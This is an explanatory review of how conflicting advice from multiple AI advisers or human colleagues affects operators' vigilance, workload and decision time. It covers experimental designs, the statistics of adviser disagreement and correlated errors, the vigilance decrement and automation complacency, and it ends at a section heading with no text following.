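# Human vigilance, workload and decision speed when AI advisers disagree with each other or with human teammates

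## The operator, the advisers and the three things measured

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system makes a recommendation and a person decides. Most research has studied one person with one system, but people increasingly get advice from two or more AI systems, or from an AI system and a human colleague. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, point to workspaces that send one prompt to several language models so that users can compare the answers. When the sources disagree, the person has to resolve the disagreement. Researchers study how this affects how well the person monitors, how much effort the work takes, and how long each decision takes.

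In an invented example, an ambulance dispatcher works a night shift with two AI routing systems. On most calls the systems recommend the same route, and she confirms it within about ten seconds. For a call at 2:14, one recommends the river bridge (eleven minutes) and the other the ring road (fourteen). She notices the mismatch, opens the bridge camera, and then checks when each system last received road data. The one recommending the bridge has had no update for forty minutes. She sends the crew by the ring road, 45 seconds after the routes appeared. On a questionnaire at the end of the shift, she rates the night as no harder than the one before.

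The dispatcher is the *operator*, the person who receives advice, watches the systems and makes the final decision. Each routing system is an *adviser*, a word that also covers older automated aids and human colleagues.

### Who disagrees with whom

The dispatcher faces a disagreement between AI advisers. If a colleague at the next desk had suggested the ring road, the disagreement would have been between an AI and a human, and she could have asked the colleague why. Both are forms of *adviser conflict*, in which two or more advisers give the operator incompatible recommendations or information about the same case.

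Advisers also disagree when they give conflicting information, even if their recommendations do not compete. In *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams* (Narayanan and Feigh, 2025), participants placed food and a generator in a storm-struck city. One AI agent advised on the food and another on the generator, so neither could directly contradict the other's advice. But each also drew a summary map of flooding and no-go areas, and in half of the experimental groups the two maps conflicted. Each agent was an *AI teammate* as well as an adviser because it had its own role in a shared task.

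A different conflict arises when an adviser contradicts the operator's own first judgement. The dispatcher might choose the ring road before looking at any screen, then see a system recommend the bridge. A single adviser can produce this conflict, and researchers sometimes create it deliberately. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same person, and in one experiment displayed the AI's answer only if it contradicted the answer the participant had just given. The term adviser conflict does not cover this situation, because the operator is one of the two sides and knows the reasons for her own view much better than those for the other. When two advisers disagree, the operator may not yet have a view of her own, and her role is closer to judging between theirs.

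### Monitoring, workload and time

Monitoring covers two activities that are easy to confuse. *Vigilance* is the ability to keep detecting rare, important events over a long watch. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, distinguish it from alertness, a general readiness to respond with no particular target, and from sustained attention, which deals with a dense stream of events. In their example, driving on an empty highway calls for vigilance, while driving through a city at rush hour calls for sustained attention. The dispatcher needs vigilance to notice at four in the morning that a data feed has frozen, and this ability tends to fade as a watch goes on. Researchers can't observe vigilance directly, so they infer it from missed signals, false alarms and slow or uneven responses.

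*Verification* means checking the evidence behind a piece of advice before acting on it, and researchers can count it in clicks or glances. The dispatcher verified twice, once with the camera and once with the update times. The literature does not always distinguish verification from vigilance. Narayanan and Feigh write of "increased vigilance" among operators who opened more map layers and took longer over their decisions. Their task was twelve rounds of placing both resources, in a session of under an hour, with no rare signal to miss. The clicks are good evidence about checking, but the experiment did not test whether the same people would catch a rare fault in the third hour of a shift.

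Workload is defined even more loosely. Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Human Mental Workload*, surveyed the field and found no universally accepted definition, though they say workload is usually measured to quantify the mental effort of performing tasks. Rey-Becerra, Tegtmeier and colleagues (2026), in *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention*, start from an international standard, ISO 10075-1, which separates the influences that act on a person from their immediate effect on that person. Following that distinction, *task load* is the external demands a task places on a person, such as two routes to compare or a crew waiting, and *workload* is the person's effort and strain in meeting those demands. Two dispatchers can face the same task load but have different workloads, because skill, experience and ways of coping differ.

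Rey-Becerra and colleagues also interviewed six dispatchers at a German energy company. The dispatchers described long stretches of passive monitoring, then a rush of simultaneous tasks and information when part of the network failed. They found the sudden change from calm to pressure especially exhausting. An average over a whole shift could easily hide that change.

The most familiar instrument for measuring workload is the *NASA-TLX* (NASA Task Load Index), a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. Its six scales include mental demand, effort and frustration. Despite its name, it measures workload, not task load in the sense above. Narayanan and Feigh use "task load" in yet another sense, for the number of clicks, which is a measure of verification.

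*Decision time* runs from the display of a case to the operator's final response. It is the easiest of the measures to record, but what it includes depends on the task and the analysis. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked people to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, showing them an AI's verdict and, in some cases, a *second opinion*, meaning a recommendation in addition to the first adviser's. Following a plan they had registered in advance, they discarded the slowest decisions, 419 out of 8,560 in their first experiment. This is a standard way to exclude people who wander off mid-task, but it may also remove some of the cases in which a person struggled longest with contradictory advice. The median participant finished the whole experiment in 176 seconds, which leaves under nine seconds for each of twenty reviews of nearly 300 words, too little to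 read one properly. Decision times from such a task therefore describe people who skim, and a delay of a few seconds there may not carry over to a control room.

These measures can change independently. The dispatcher's verification and decision time both rose, but her workload rating at the end of the shift did not change. She may have found the extra checking easy, or it may have taken effort that didn't show in a rating covering eight hours of work. Her vigilance could even have fallen while her verification rose, because she spent most of those 45 seconds looking at a bridge and might have missed a warning about another ambulance.

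Narayanan and Feigh gave half of their 80 participants a *team model*, here a short briefing on how the agents processed information and where they erred. Participants without the briefing opened more information and took longer, both when the agents' maps agreed and when they conflicted. But Narayanan and Feigh report differences in NASA-TLX ratings of mental demand and effort only for the groups with conflicting maps, so with agreeing maps, people without the briefing checked more and took longer without reporting detectably more effort. Each group had only 20 people, so the study could have missed a modest difference in the ratings. It also compared people with and without a briefing, not conflict and agreement, so it shows that the measures can diverge, but not that conflict makes them diverge.

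### First judgement, advice, final judgement

Most laboratory studies of advice use an arrangement called the *judge-adviser system*. The participant (the "judge", here the operator) first gives an answer unaided, then sees the advice, and then gives a final answer. The difference between the two answers reveals what the advice did. For numerical estimates, researchers express it as the weight of advice:

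weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the dispatcher first guesses that a journey will take 20 minutes, an adviser says 30, and she revises to 23. She has moved 3 of the 10 minutes toward the adviser's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.3. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it fully. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found average weights between 0.32, for advisers whose description suggested poor advice, and 0.48, for those who sounded expert. People therefore tend to give their own estimate more weight than the adviser's, even where a simple average of the two would usually be more accurate.

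The formula works better for one adviser than for two who disagree. If a second adviser in the same example says 14 minutes, the operator's revision from 20 to 23 gives that adviser a weight of −0.5, which is outside the scale of 0 to 1. The weight would be the same whether the operator rejected the second adviser or took both seriously and landed near their average of 22.

Studies that ask people to choose between options instead count how often they change their answers. Tsuchiya and Baba had 348 people make 50 predictions each, such as whether a person described in a census profile earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered and rated their confidence, read advice from one, three or five AI models with a short explanation from each, and then answered again. When the models disagreed, the researchers defined reliance as following the majority.

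This design allows only two possible answers, so when two advisers disagree, one of them must support the operator's first answer. Tsuchiya and Baba also had participants pick out the features each model had relied on, to make sure they had read the advice. That is a sensible precaution, but it means that a larger panel takes longer to get through whether or not its members agree.

In the main variant of the arrangement, the advice is on screen from the start and the operator answers only once. Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, call this concurrent advice, in contrast to the sequential advice of the judge-adviser system. Lu and colleagues chose it because many real jobs work this way, including the dispatcher's. However, nobody knows what the operator would have answered alone. The advice may also act as an anchor, a first reference point that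 pulls the operator's judgement towards it before they have properly looked at the case.

The effect of timing is less clear than the anchoring argument suggests. In the first experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 80 people worked either with the AI's answer on screen from the start or with the option of calling it up. They called it up on about 27% of the trials where they had the option, and their overall accuracy was much the same either way. They tended to follow the advice more when they had asked for it. These results come from a single adviser and may not hold when two advisers are consulted after the operator has recorded a first judgement, because the operator then has that judgement to defend.

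### Two ways of being wrong about advice

*Over-reliance* is following advice that is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting advice that is right. Lu and colleagues measure both against the AI's recommendation. Over-reliance (O) is the share of cases in which the participant agreed with the AI, among those where it was wrong. Under-reliance (U) is the share in which the participant disagreed, among those where it was right. If the AI is right in a proportion *a* of cases and there are only two possible answers, accuracy follows directly:

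accuracy = a(1 − U) + (1 − a)(1 − O)

In their experiment the AI was right on 15 of the 20 reviews, so *a* was 0.75. Each percentage point of added under-reliance then cancels three points of reduced over-reliance, and this ratio rises with the AI's accuracy. An intervention can make people much better at catching the AI's mistakes without making them more accurate overall, because the AI makes few mistakes to catch.

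When advisers conflict, over-reliance and under-reliance also need a reference point. If the bridge had been the right route, the dispatcher would have under-relied on one system and over-relied on the other in a single decision. Lu and colleagues use the AI as the reference, while Tsuchiya and Baba use the majority of the panel, so the same behaviour can count as a different kind of error in each study.

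### What conflict might do

Researchers have two opposed expectations about disagreement between advisers. The hopeful one is that it alerts the operator to a possible mistake. A contradiction shows that at least one adviser is wrong, so the operator has a reason to check, which agreement would not provide. Before their experiments, Lu and colleagues suggested that people who see the AI and a peer disagree may evaluate the AI's recommendation more critically and use it more intelligently. Earlier researchers had suggested the same about human advisers, reasoning that conflict weakens blind trust in any one of them.

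The less hopeful view is that conflict mostly adds work, delay and doubt. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a taxonomy of risks drawn from the literature, describes users who must reconcile conflicting outputs from networks of AI agents, grow tired of verifying them and may end up confused or unable to act. This account is plausible, but it is not an experimental result. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) listed managing multiple AI systems among its research gaps and called for studies of how these systems affect operators' performance and how much mental effort it takes to keep track of them.

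Both views predict slower decisions and more clicks, since checking and hesitating can each produce them, so neither measure can show which view is right. The views do predict different errors. If conflict prompts people to check the advice, over-reliance should fall without a matching rise in under-reliance, and accuracy should improve. If it mainly adds doubt, people will rely less on good and bad advice alike. Lu and colleagues found something closer to the second pattern when a second opinion accompanied every case. Over-reliance fell, under-reliance rose, decisions took longer, and accuracy did not change significantly.

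Tsuchiya and Baba's results suggest that the amount of conflict matters too. When one of five AI advisers dissented, participants' final answers were more accurate than their first ones in all three prediction tasks. When the panel split three to two, the advice did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the tasks, which the researchers attribute to confusion. However, they did not assign the splits at random. The splits arose wherever the models happened to disagree, and cases that divide the models more evenly are probably harder and have a less reliable majority. The advice would then have been less useful on those cases even if the disagreement confused no one.

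## How experiments create disagreement

Disagreement between Tsuchiya and Baba's models arose naturally, so it tended to occur on hard cases. Other researchers write the disagreement themselves or choose advisers who are likely to disagree. The method determines whether a slow or mistaken answer is evidence about the effect of disagreement or only about the cases on which advisers disagree.

### Writing the conflict or finding it

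Scripting the advice gives researchers the most control. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), a study of self-diagnosis, used this method with 81 people. They read short descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses, and then listened to a spoken recommendation. Participants thought the voice was an AI's, but the researchers had written a short argument for every diagnosis in advance. The software played either the argument for the participant's own choice or the argument for a different one. Each person heard four confirmations and four contradictions, assigned at random, so the difficulty of a case did not affect whether conflict occurred.

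Final answers took 6.0 seconds on average after a contradiction and 2.7 seconds after a confirmation. A statistical model that allowed for differences between people and cases put the ratio at about 1.8. Timing started when the answer options reappeared after the recording, so it excludes listening time and any thinking people did while they listened. Some of the delay may be the time it takes to pick a new answer, since participants switched after 46% of contradictions and about 1% of confirmations. The researchers did not score diagnoses as correct or incorrect, so the results don't show whether the extra seconds improved the decisions. The conflict was between the advice and the participant's own first judgement, not between two advisers.

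Researchers can also script a conflict between two advisers. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants made numerical forecasts with advice from an "enterprise" AI and a "personal" AI. In some rounds, the enterprise AI's recommendation was as far from the true outcome as the personal AI's, but on the opposite side. If the true figure was 100 and the personal AI recommended 110, the enterprise AI recommended 90. Participants did not know this rule. It guarantees a conflict, but it also makes the average of the two recommendations exactly right, except where the permitted range of answers prevents this. Participants who average the two will therefore do very well, and better accuracy in those rounds would result from the script.

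The alternative is to use advisers who really differ. Tsuchiya and Baba selected models that were each right on exactly 70% of the cases, while Lu and colleagues picked human advisers from a pilot study according to how often they had agreed with the AI. Real advisers make realistic mistakes and disagree on the kinds of cases where advisers would disagree in practice, but this realism makes it harder to isolate how conflict itself affects people.

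### Why conflict cases come with worse advice

Consider two advisers who answer yes-or-no questions. Each is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more or less likely. Both are right with probability *p*², and both are wrong with probability (1 − *p*)². They disagree when exactly one of them is right, which can happen in two ways:

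disagreement rate = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.8, both advisers are right on 64% of cases, both are wrong on 4%, and they disagree on the remaining 32%. When they agree, their shared answer is correct 94% of the time (64 of every 68 cases). When they disagree, one is right and the other wrong, so each is right half the time.

An experimenter who compares agreement trials with conflict trials is therefore comparing excellent advice with advice no better than chance. On conflict trials, the two recommendations cancel out, and the operator has to work out the case more or less unaided. People would probably be slower and less accurate on these trials even if disagreement itself had no effect on attention or effort.

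More accurate advisers make conflict rarer but do nothing for the quality of the advice when it occurs:

| Accuracy of each adviser | Share of cases with disagreement | Accuracy when they agree | Accuracy of each when they disagree | Cases needed for about 20 conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32% | 94.1% | 50% | 63 |
| 90% | 18% | 98.8% | 50% | 111 |
| 95% | 9.5% | 99.7% | 50% | 211 |
| 99% | 2.0% | 99.99% | 50% | 1,010 |

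The last column shows why laboratory advisers are often mediocre. A participant who made 20 decisions with two independent advisers, each 99% accurate, would most likely see no conflict. Lu and colleagues avoided training a highly accurate model because they needed enough wrong advice to study. Two independent advisers at 75% would disagree on 37.5% of cases, and operators may well treat contradictions differently when they meet them in about one case in three rather than one in fifty.

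When an AI and a senior doctor disagree about a real breast X-ray, which one is right can be fairly close to a coin toss. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* compared an AI's readings with those of doctors in Singapore. Consultants, the most senior group, agreed with the AI on 84% of readings. When they disagreed, on 319 readings, the AI was right in 174 (55%) and the consultant in 145 (45%). When junior residents disagreed with the AI, it was right more often, in 560 of 838 readings (67%).

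The difference between the groups is what one would expect when one adviser is better than the other. If adviser A is right with probability *p* and adviser B with probability *q*, and their errors are independent, then

probability that A is right, given a disagreement = *p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)]

If adviser A is 90% accurate and adviser B is 80% accurate, A is right in 69% of their disagreements. An operator who knows that A is better should usually side with it, and will do better than chance. But A is much less accurate in these cases than it is overall.

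The calculation so far was based on all cases being equally hard, which they rarely are. Suppose instead that half the cases are easy, with each adviser right 95% of the time, and half are hard, with each right 65% of the time. Average accuracy is still 80%, but the advisers now disagree on 9.5% of the easy cases and 45.5% of the hard ones, so about 83% of all conflicts come from the hard half. If the same cases are hard for people, conflict trials combine poor advice with a difficult question, and either could slow the operator down.

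### What shared errors change

Varying difficulty has another consequence. Advisers who both struggle with the same hard cases will make more of their mistakes together than independent advisers would. Similar training data or similar methods can have the same effect. If *w* is the share of cases on which both advisers are wrong, then for two equally accurate advisers

disagreement rate = 2(1 − *p* − *w*)

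When advisers share more of their errors, they disagree less often and their agreement is less reliable. With *p* = 0.8 and independent errors, *w* is 4%, which gives the 32% disagreement rate above, and the advisers' shared answer is right 94% of the time. If *w* rises to 10%, they disagree on only 20% of cases, and their shared answer is right 87.5% of the time. If they make all their mistakes together, they never disagree, and the second adviser adds nothing to the first. When they do disagree, each is still right half the time, because they are equally accurate.

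Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, whereas random choice among those options would give 33%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them on different architectures. An organisation that buys two leading models to get independent opinions may find them less independent than it expected.

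That 60% does not translate directly into *w*, because Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong. The figure matters most when there are more than two possible answers. Two advisers can then both be wrong and still disagree, which gives the operator a reason to check. If they choose the same wrong answer, the operator gets no such warning.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on a benchmark of legal questions. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, so a dissenting model was right on many of the questions the majority got wrong, but an operator would have had to work out which dissenter to believe.

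### When the second adviser speaks, and who hears the conflict

A researcher with two advisers must also decide whether to show their advice together or in sequence. If both recommendations appear at once, the decision time includes reading the case, reading the advice and dealing with any contradiction, and these parts are hard to separate. With sequential advice, the researcher can start timing when the contradicting advice arrives, but the operator may have already chosen an answer. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in medical emergencies, cites earlier findings that people accept a recommendation less readily when it comes after their own initial decision.

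Order may also change how long a diagnosis takes. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a randomised trial in which clinicians diagnosed cases with an AI that gave its opinion either first or second. Cases took an average of 631 seconds when the AI went first and 688 when it went second, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.11). The researchers then removed six participants who had not followed the instructions, and the gap grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. But all six came from the group in which the AI went second, so the remaining groups were no longer the ones that random assignment had created. The averages also combine cases on which the clinician and the AI agreed with cases on which they disagreed, so they don't measure how much time disagreement adds.

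Breast screening is a natural example of advice in sequence. In routine double reading, two radiologists interpret the images independently, and an arbitrator resolves any disagreement. The arbitrator therefore sees only the cases on which the advisers conflict, which are the cases on which the advice is worst. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* instead had four radiologists review the images of 220 women with a first reader's marks in view. The first reader was sometimes a radiologist and sometimes an AI. The researchers concealed which it was for half of the cases, so they could compare responses to the same kind of marks with and without a label. Experiments on conflict between humans and machines need a similar precaution, because people may react to who disagrees rather than to the disagreement itself.

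Researchers can also choose how many conditions, such as frequent or rare conflict, each person sees. Each person sees one condition in a *between-subjects* design and all of them in a *within-subjects* design.

A less obvious difficulty with the between-subjects arrangement is that frequent disagreement can give participants a reason to distrust the advisers even when they agree. If two advisers' errors are independent, they can disagree on half of all yes-or-no cases only if at least one of them is guessing. A participant who sees that much conflict therefore has good reason to distrust at least one adviser on every case. Platanios (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, showed that this inference can be made formally for computer classifiers. When a set of classifiers makes independent errors, their error rates can be calculated exactly from how often they agree, without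 knowing the right answers. People may make a rough version of this inference without noticing.

That inference would have been sound in Lu and colleagues' study. The AI there was right on 75% of the reviews, and one group saw human advisers who agreed with it on about 30%. Those advisers could have been right on at most 55% of the reviews, the 25% that the AI got wrong plus the 30% on which they agreed with it. Participants in that group therefore had both more conflict and a worse second adviser, and either could have caused a difference between groups.

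Within-subjects designs are better for measuring decision time because they compare each person with themselves, and some people read twice as fast as others. But experience with one condition can affect behaviour in the next. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, every participant completed the blocks and scenarios in the same order, so practice and fatigue could also cause differences between earlier and later conditions. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues reduced this problem by shuffling confirmations and contradictions within each block.

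### An experiment that held accuracy fixed

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) make the most direct attempt to separate conflict from bad advice. They note that in earlier experiments advice quality was lower when AI outputs disagreed, and they designed their materials to break that link.

Their 240 participants judged whether the asking price of a used car was reasonable or too high. All lived in Germany or Austria and had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, but none was a professional dealer or appraiser. The listings came from a German car-sales website, and three independent automotive experts supplied the correct answers. For each listing, the researchers sent the language model GPT-5.1 three separate requests, one with the photographs, one with the specifications (such as mileage and year), and one with both. The answer to the request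 with both served as the overall advice.

The researchers then selected 64 listings: 32 on which the photo-based and specification-based assessments agreed, and 32 on which they conflicted. The overall advice was right on 24 listings in each set, so its accuracy was 75% whether or not the assessments agreed. Each participant judged 16 listings, eight from each set.

The experiment had a 2×2 between-subjects design with four groups of 60 people. Half of the participants saw only the overall advice, while the other half also saw the two separate assessments behind it. Half of the people in each condition also received short written explanations. Agreement varied within subjects, because everyone judged some listings on which the assessments agreed and some on which they conflicted. Participants who saw only the overall advice could not know that the assessments sometimes conflicted.

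The table gives the rates for following the overall advice when it was right and overriding it when it was wrong, averaged over participants with and without explanations:

| | Separate assessments hidden | Separate assessments shown |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice, assessments agreed | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Followed correct advice, assessments conflicted | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Overrode wrong advice, assessments agreed | 37.5% | 25.0% |
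| Overrode wrong advice, assessments conflicted | 46.2% | 46.7% |

When the assessments agreed, showing them made people more willing to follow the advice, even though agreement did not indicate whether the advice was right. People accepted more good advice but caught fewer mistakes. When the assessments conflicted, showing them barely changed either rate. Mishra and colleagues had predicted that the separate assessments would help most in these cases, but the data did not support this.

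Nearly all of the gap between agreement and conflict comes from the reassuring effect of visible agreement. People followed correct advice 80.0% of the time when they saw agreement and 69.4% when they saw conflict, but they also followed it about 69% of the time on the conflict listings when the assessments were hidden. Without the column for hidden assessments, a reader would probably conclude that conflict makes people sceptical. Any study that compares agreement with conflict and has no neutral baseline could lead to the same mistake, including studies of decision time, where an apparent delay under conflict might really be time saved under agreement.

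Overall accuracy was 61.8% with only the overall advice and 66.9% with both the assessments and explanations. Every group scored below the 75% that a person could have reached by always accepting the AI's advice. Participants overrode the AI on 30.5% of trials, and in doing so they rejected correct advice more than twice as often as they corrected a mistake. Explanations modestly improved overall accuracy, but the separate assessments had no statistically clear effect on it.

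Several features of the experiment limit what the null result for conflict can show. The task allowed only two answers, so on every conflict listing the overall advice had to match one of the two assessments, and participants who saw all three outputs saw two agree against one. The outputs also came from one model, so this was closer to one adviser showing mixed evidence than to two advisers in dispute. Participants received no feedback on their answers, so they could not learn whether conflict was a useful warning. The experiment was designed so that it was not, but in ordinary use it often would be, so people who trusted agreement may have been applying a rule that serves them well elsewhere.

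Two sets of listings can also differ in difficulty for people even when the AI is equally accurate on both. Participants who couldn't see the separate assessments overrode wrong advice more often on the conflict listings (46.2%) than on the agreement listings (37.5%). Since they couldn't see the conflict, something about the cars or prices may have made the mistakes on the conflict listings easier to spot. The evidence is weak because each set contained only eight listings with wrong advice.

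Mishra and colleagues also recorded how long participants spent on each listing and measured workload by averaging answers to three questions modelled on the NASA-TLX, about mental demand, effort and frustration. The paper reports no results for either measure, and the study's design would have made both hard to interpret.

Participants had to spend at least 20 seconds on each listing before they could move on, which discourages careless clicking but hides how long faster decisions would have taken. Suppose a participant would need 9 seconds when the assessments agree and 17 when they conflict. The software records 20 seconds for both, so the 8-second difference disappears. For someone who would need 15 and 26 seconds, it records 20 and 26, so an 11-second difference shrinks to 6. The most information is lost about the fastest participants, and an average across everyone would understate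 any delay caused by conflicting assessments.

Participants rated their workload only once, after judging all 16 listings, eight with agreement and eight with conflict. Researchers could use those ratings to compare people who saw the separate assessments with people who did not, but they could not tell how much of one person's score came from agreement and how much from conflict. In *Agentic Path Maps* (2026), people who saw an AI-produced analysis that disagreed with their prior view reported more *intrinsic* cognitive load (how demanding the material itself seemed) and less *germane* load (the effort that goes into understanding) than people who saw one that agreed. That conflict was also between a person and a single source, but the result suggests that people can report the difference if their ratings cover only one kind of case.

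### What a clean test needs

With two advisers and two possible answers, perfect matching is impossible. In a conflict exactly one adviser is right, so their average accuracy is 50%, and agreeing advisers could match that only by being wrong half the time. Mishra and colleagues avoided the problem by fixing the accuracy of one designated recommendation. Other ways out are numerical estimates, where both advisers can be equally far from the truth whether or not they agree, and questions with more than two options. Within those constraints, a study that isolates the effect of conflict on checking, workload and decision time needs:

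- Matched accuracy and difficulty. The designated advice should be right equally often on agreement and conflict cases, and people working without advice should find the two sets equally hard. A pilot study can establish this.
- An agreement control. Some participants or trials should have the same number of advisers in agreement, so that the effect of conflict does not get mixed up with the effect of a second voice. Showing the same cases with the disagreement hidden adds the neutral baseline.
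- Equal amounts of text. If conflict brings an extra explanation or a longer display, part of any delay is reading time.
- Measures for each trial. These include decision time without an enforced minimum, a count of the evidence the person opened, and a brief effort rating straight after the case.

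## Monitoring several aids over a long watch

The experiments by Lu and colleagues and by Narayanan and Feigh were short, but a dispatcher on a night shift may wait hours for a conflict that matters. Whether she notices it depends partly on how well people watch for rare events and partly on how they come to treat machines that are usually right.

### From the clock test to signal detection

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to investigate why trained British radar operators on long patrols were missing German submarines. In his laboratory version of the job, people watched a clock hand move in regular steps for two hours and reported its rare double jumps. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more gradually after that. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter, later experiments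 typically found that the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half coming in the first 15. These patterns are averages, and Hemmerich and colleagues point out that individuals rarely follow them closely.

Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline in vigilance, while urging people to pay attention had no effect (Klein and Feltmate, 2025, *The vigilance decrement*).

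A falling detection rate doesn't show what has gone wrong. Researchers therefore also count *false alarms*, which are reports of a signal that was not there, alongside *hits*, which are correct detections. Signal detection theory combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity (d′), or how well the person can tell signals from non-signals, and a measure of the criterion (c), or how much evidence the person needs before responding:

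d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. The invented figures below show three ways performance can deteriorate during a watch.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Later: more reluctant to respond | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
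| Later: less able to recognise a signal | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Later: unchanged, but looking away a fifth of the time | 67% | 13% | 1.6 | 0.3 |

The hit rate is nearly the same in all three later rows. In the last row, the person's eyesight and judgement are unchanged, but the calculation gives lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion. Klein and Feltmate raise this problem with the standard measures: someone who stops attending produces fewer hits and false alarms, which is hard to distinguish from a real change in sensitivity and criterion. False alarms are also scarce in many tasks, and Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) warn in *Beyond detection rate* that sensitivity and criterion can't be calculated reliably from so few.

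This helps explain why researchers have disagreed for decades about what declines. Reviewers in the 1970s mostly attributed the decline to a stricter criterion. A 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions found an average drop in sensitivity of 0.71 standardised units, across many kinds of task. More recent work has again favoured other explanations. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* describes an experiment in which people made easy and hard judgements of the distance between two small marks. Varying the difficulty helps separate lapses from poor discrimination, because an attentive person should almost never miss an obvious signal. Over the watch, lapses, guessing and response bias changed, but sensitivity did not.

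It is also unclear how much of this applies to comparing recommendations, which requires more thought than spotting a double jump. In a monitoring task that relied on judgement more than perception, *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes* found that lapses increased over time but had only a modest effect on people's responses. Hemmerich and colleagues also cite a study of mammogram reading in which sensitivity did not fall. A dispatcher's attention may therefore decline less than the clock test suggests, at least while she is working on calls.

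### Depletion, boredom and effort

One explanation of the decline is that telling rare signals from non-signals uses up a limited mental resource faster than people can restore it. Hemmerich and colleagues cite experiments in which harder tasks produced steeper declines, as this account predicts, and sleep deprivation made the problem worse. The main rival explanation is boredom. A monotonous task demands too little, so attention drifts to other thoughts. Some experiments support this too. People have performed worse on an undemanding watch alone than with a second task added, and they report more off-task thoughts as time passes.

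Other researchers doubt that performance declines because a mental resource runs out. According to the opportunity-cost model, people continually weigh the value of staying on the task against the value of doing or thinking about something else, often without being aware of it. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, point to experiments in which greater motivation and interest reduced both mind wandering and the decline in performance, which would be surprising if people had simply exhausted a resource. But Hemmerich and colleagues note that rewards improve performance only briefly, which fits depletion better. Lupiáñez and colleagues conclude that no single theory yet accounts for the decline.

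Grier (2003) describes vigilance tasks as imposing a substantial workload and often causing stress, and interprets high workload ratings as support for depletion rather than a simple loss of arousal. These ratings count against the idea that an uneventful watch is restful, but they don't rule out boredom, because forcing oneself to attend to something dull also takes effort. In studies of AI advisers, workload may therefore already be high before any conflict occurs.

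The theories predict different effects of conflict. If attention depends on a limited resource, every contradiction the dispatcher resolves leaves her with less of it for the rest of the shift. If the problem is monotony, an occasional contradiction might restore her attention, as Mackworth's telephone call did.

Experiments with several displays do not settle which of these views is right, because their results conflict. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes a study in which people watched three displays at once and their performance declined from the first signal. In other experiments, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, though they missed a fair number of signals throughout. An operator with many advisers could therefore perform steadily but poorly, and a study that measured only change over time would not detect the poor performance.

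### Complacency about a familiar aid

When a machine does the monitoring, the operator has to notice what it misses. *Complacency* is reduced checking of an aid that is usually right. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance.

Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions in a flight simulator. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than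 those whose routine varied.

When monitoring was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, and reliability made no difference. Ordinary fading of attention does not easily explain this result, because it should also affect people who have nothing else to do. The result suggests that people with several tasks shifted their attention from the display that seemed to need it least to those that needed it more. A dispatcher who is taking calls and talking to crews is in a similar position.

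The experiment mainly compared constant with varying reliability, rather than good aids with bad ones. People who cite it as a warning against excellent automation can easily miss this. A predictable aid may encourage people to stop checking even if it is mediocre, while an aid whose performance visibly varies gives them a reason to continue.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a later review, found complacency in both experts and novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. The psychological mechanism is less certain. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* tested whether a reliable aid lets the mind wander. Among 16 people supervising an automated system, mind wandering did not depend on the system's reliability. A sample that small could easily miss a moderate effect, but the result fits the explanation that tasks compete for attention, since people can neglect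 a display while concentrating on something else.

### Catching what the automation missed

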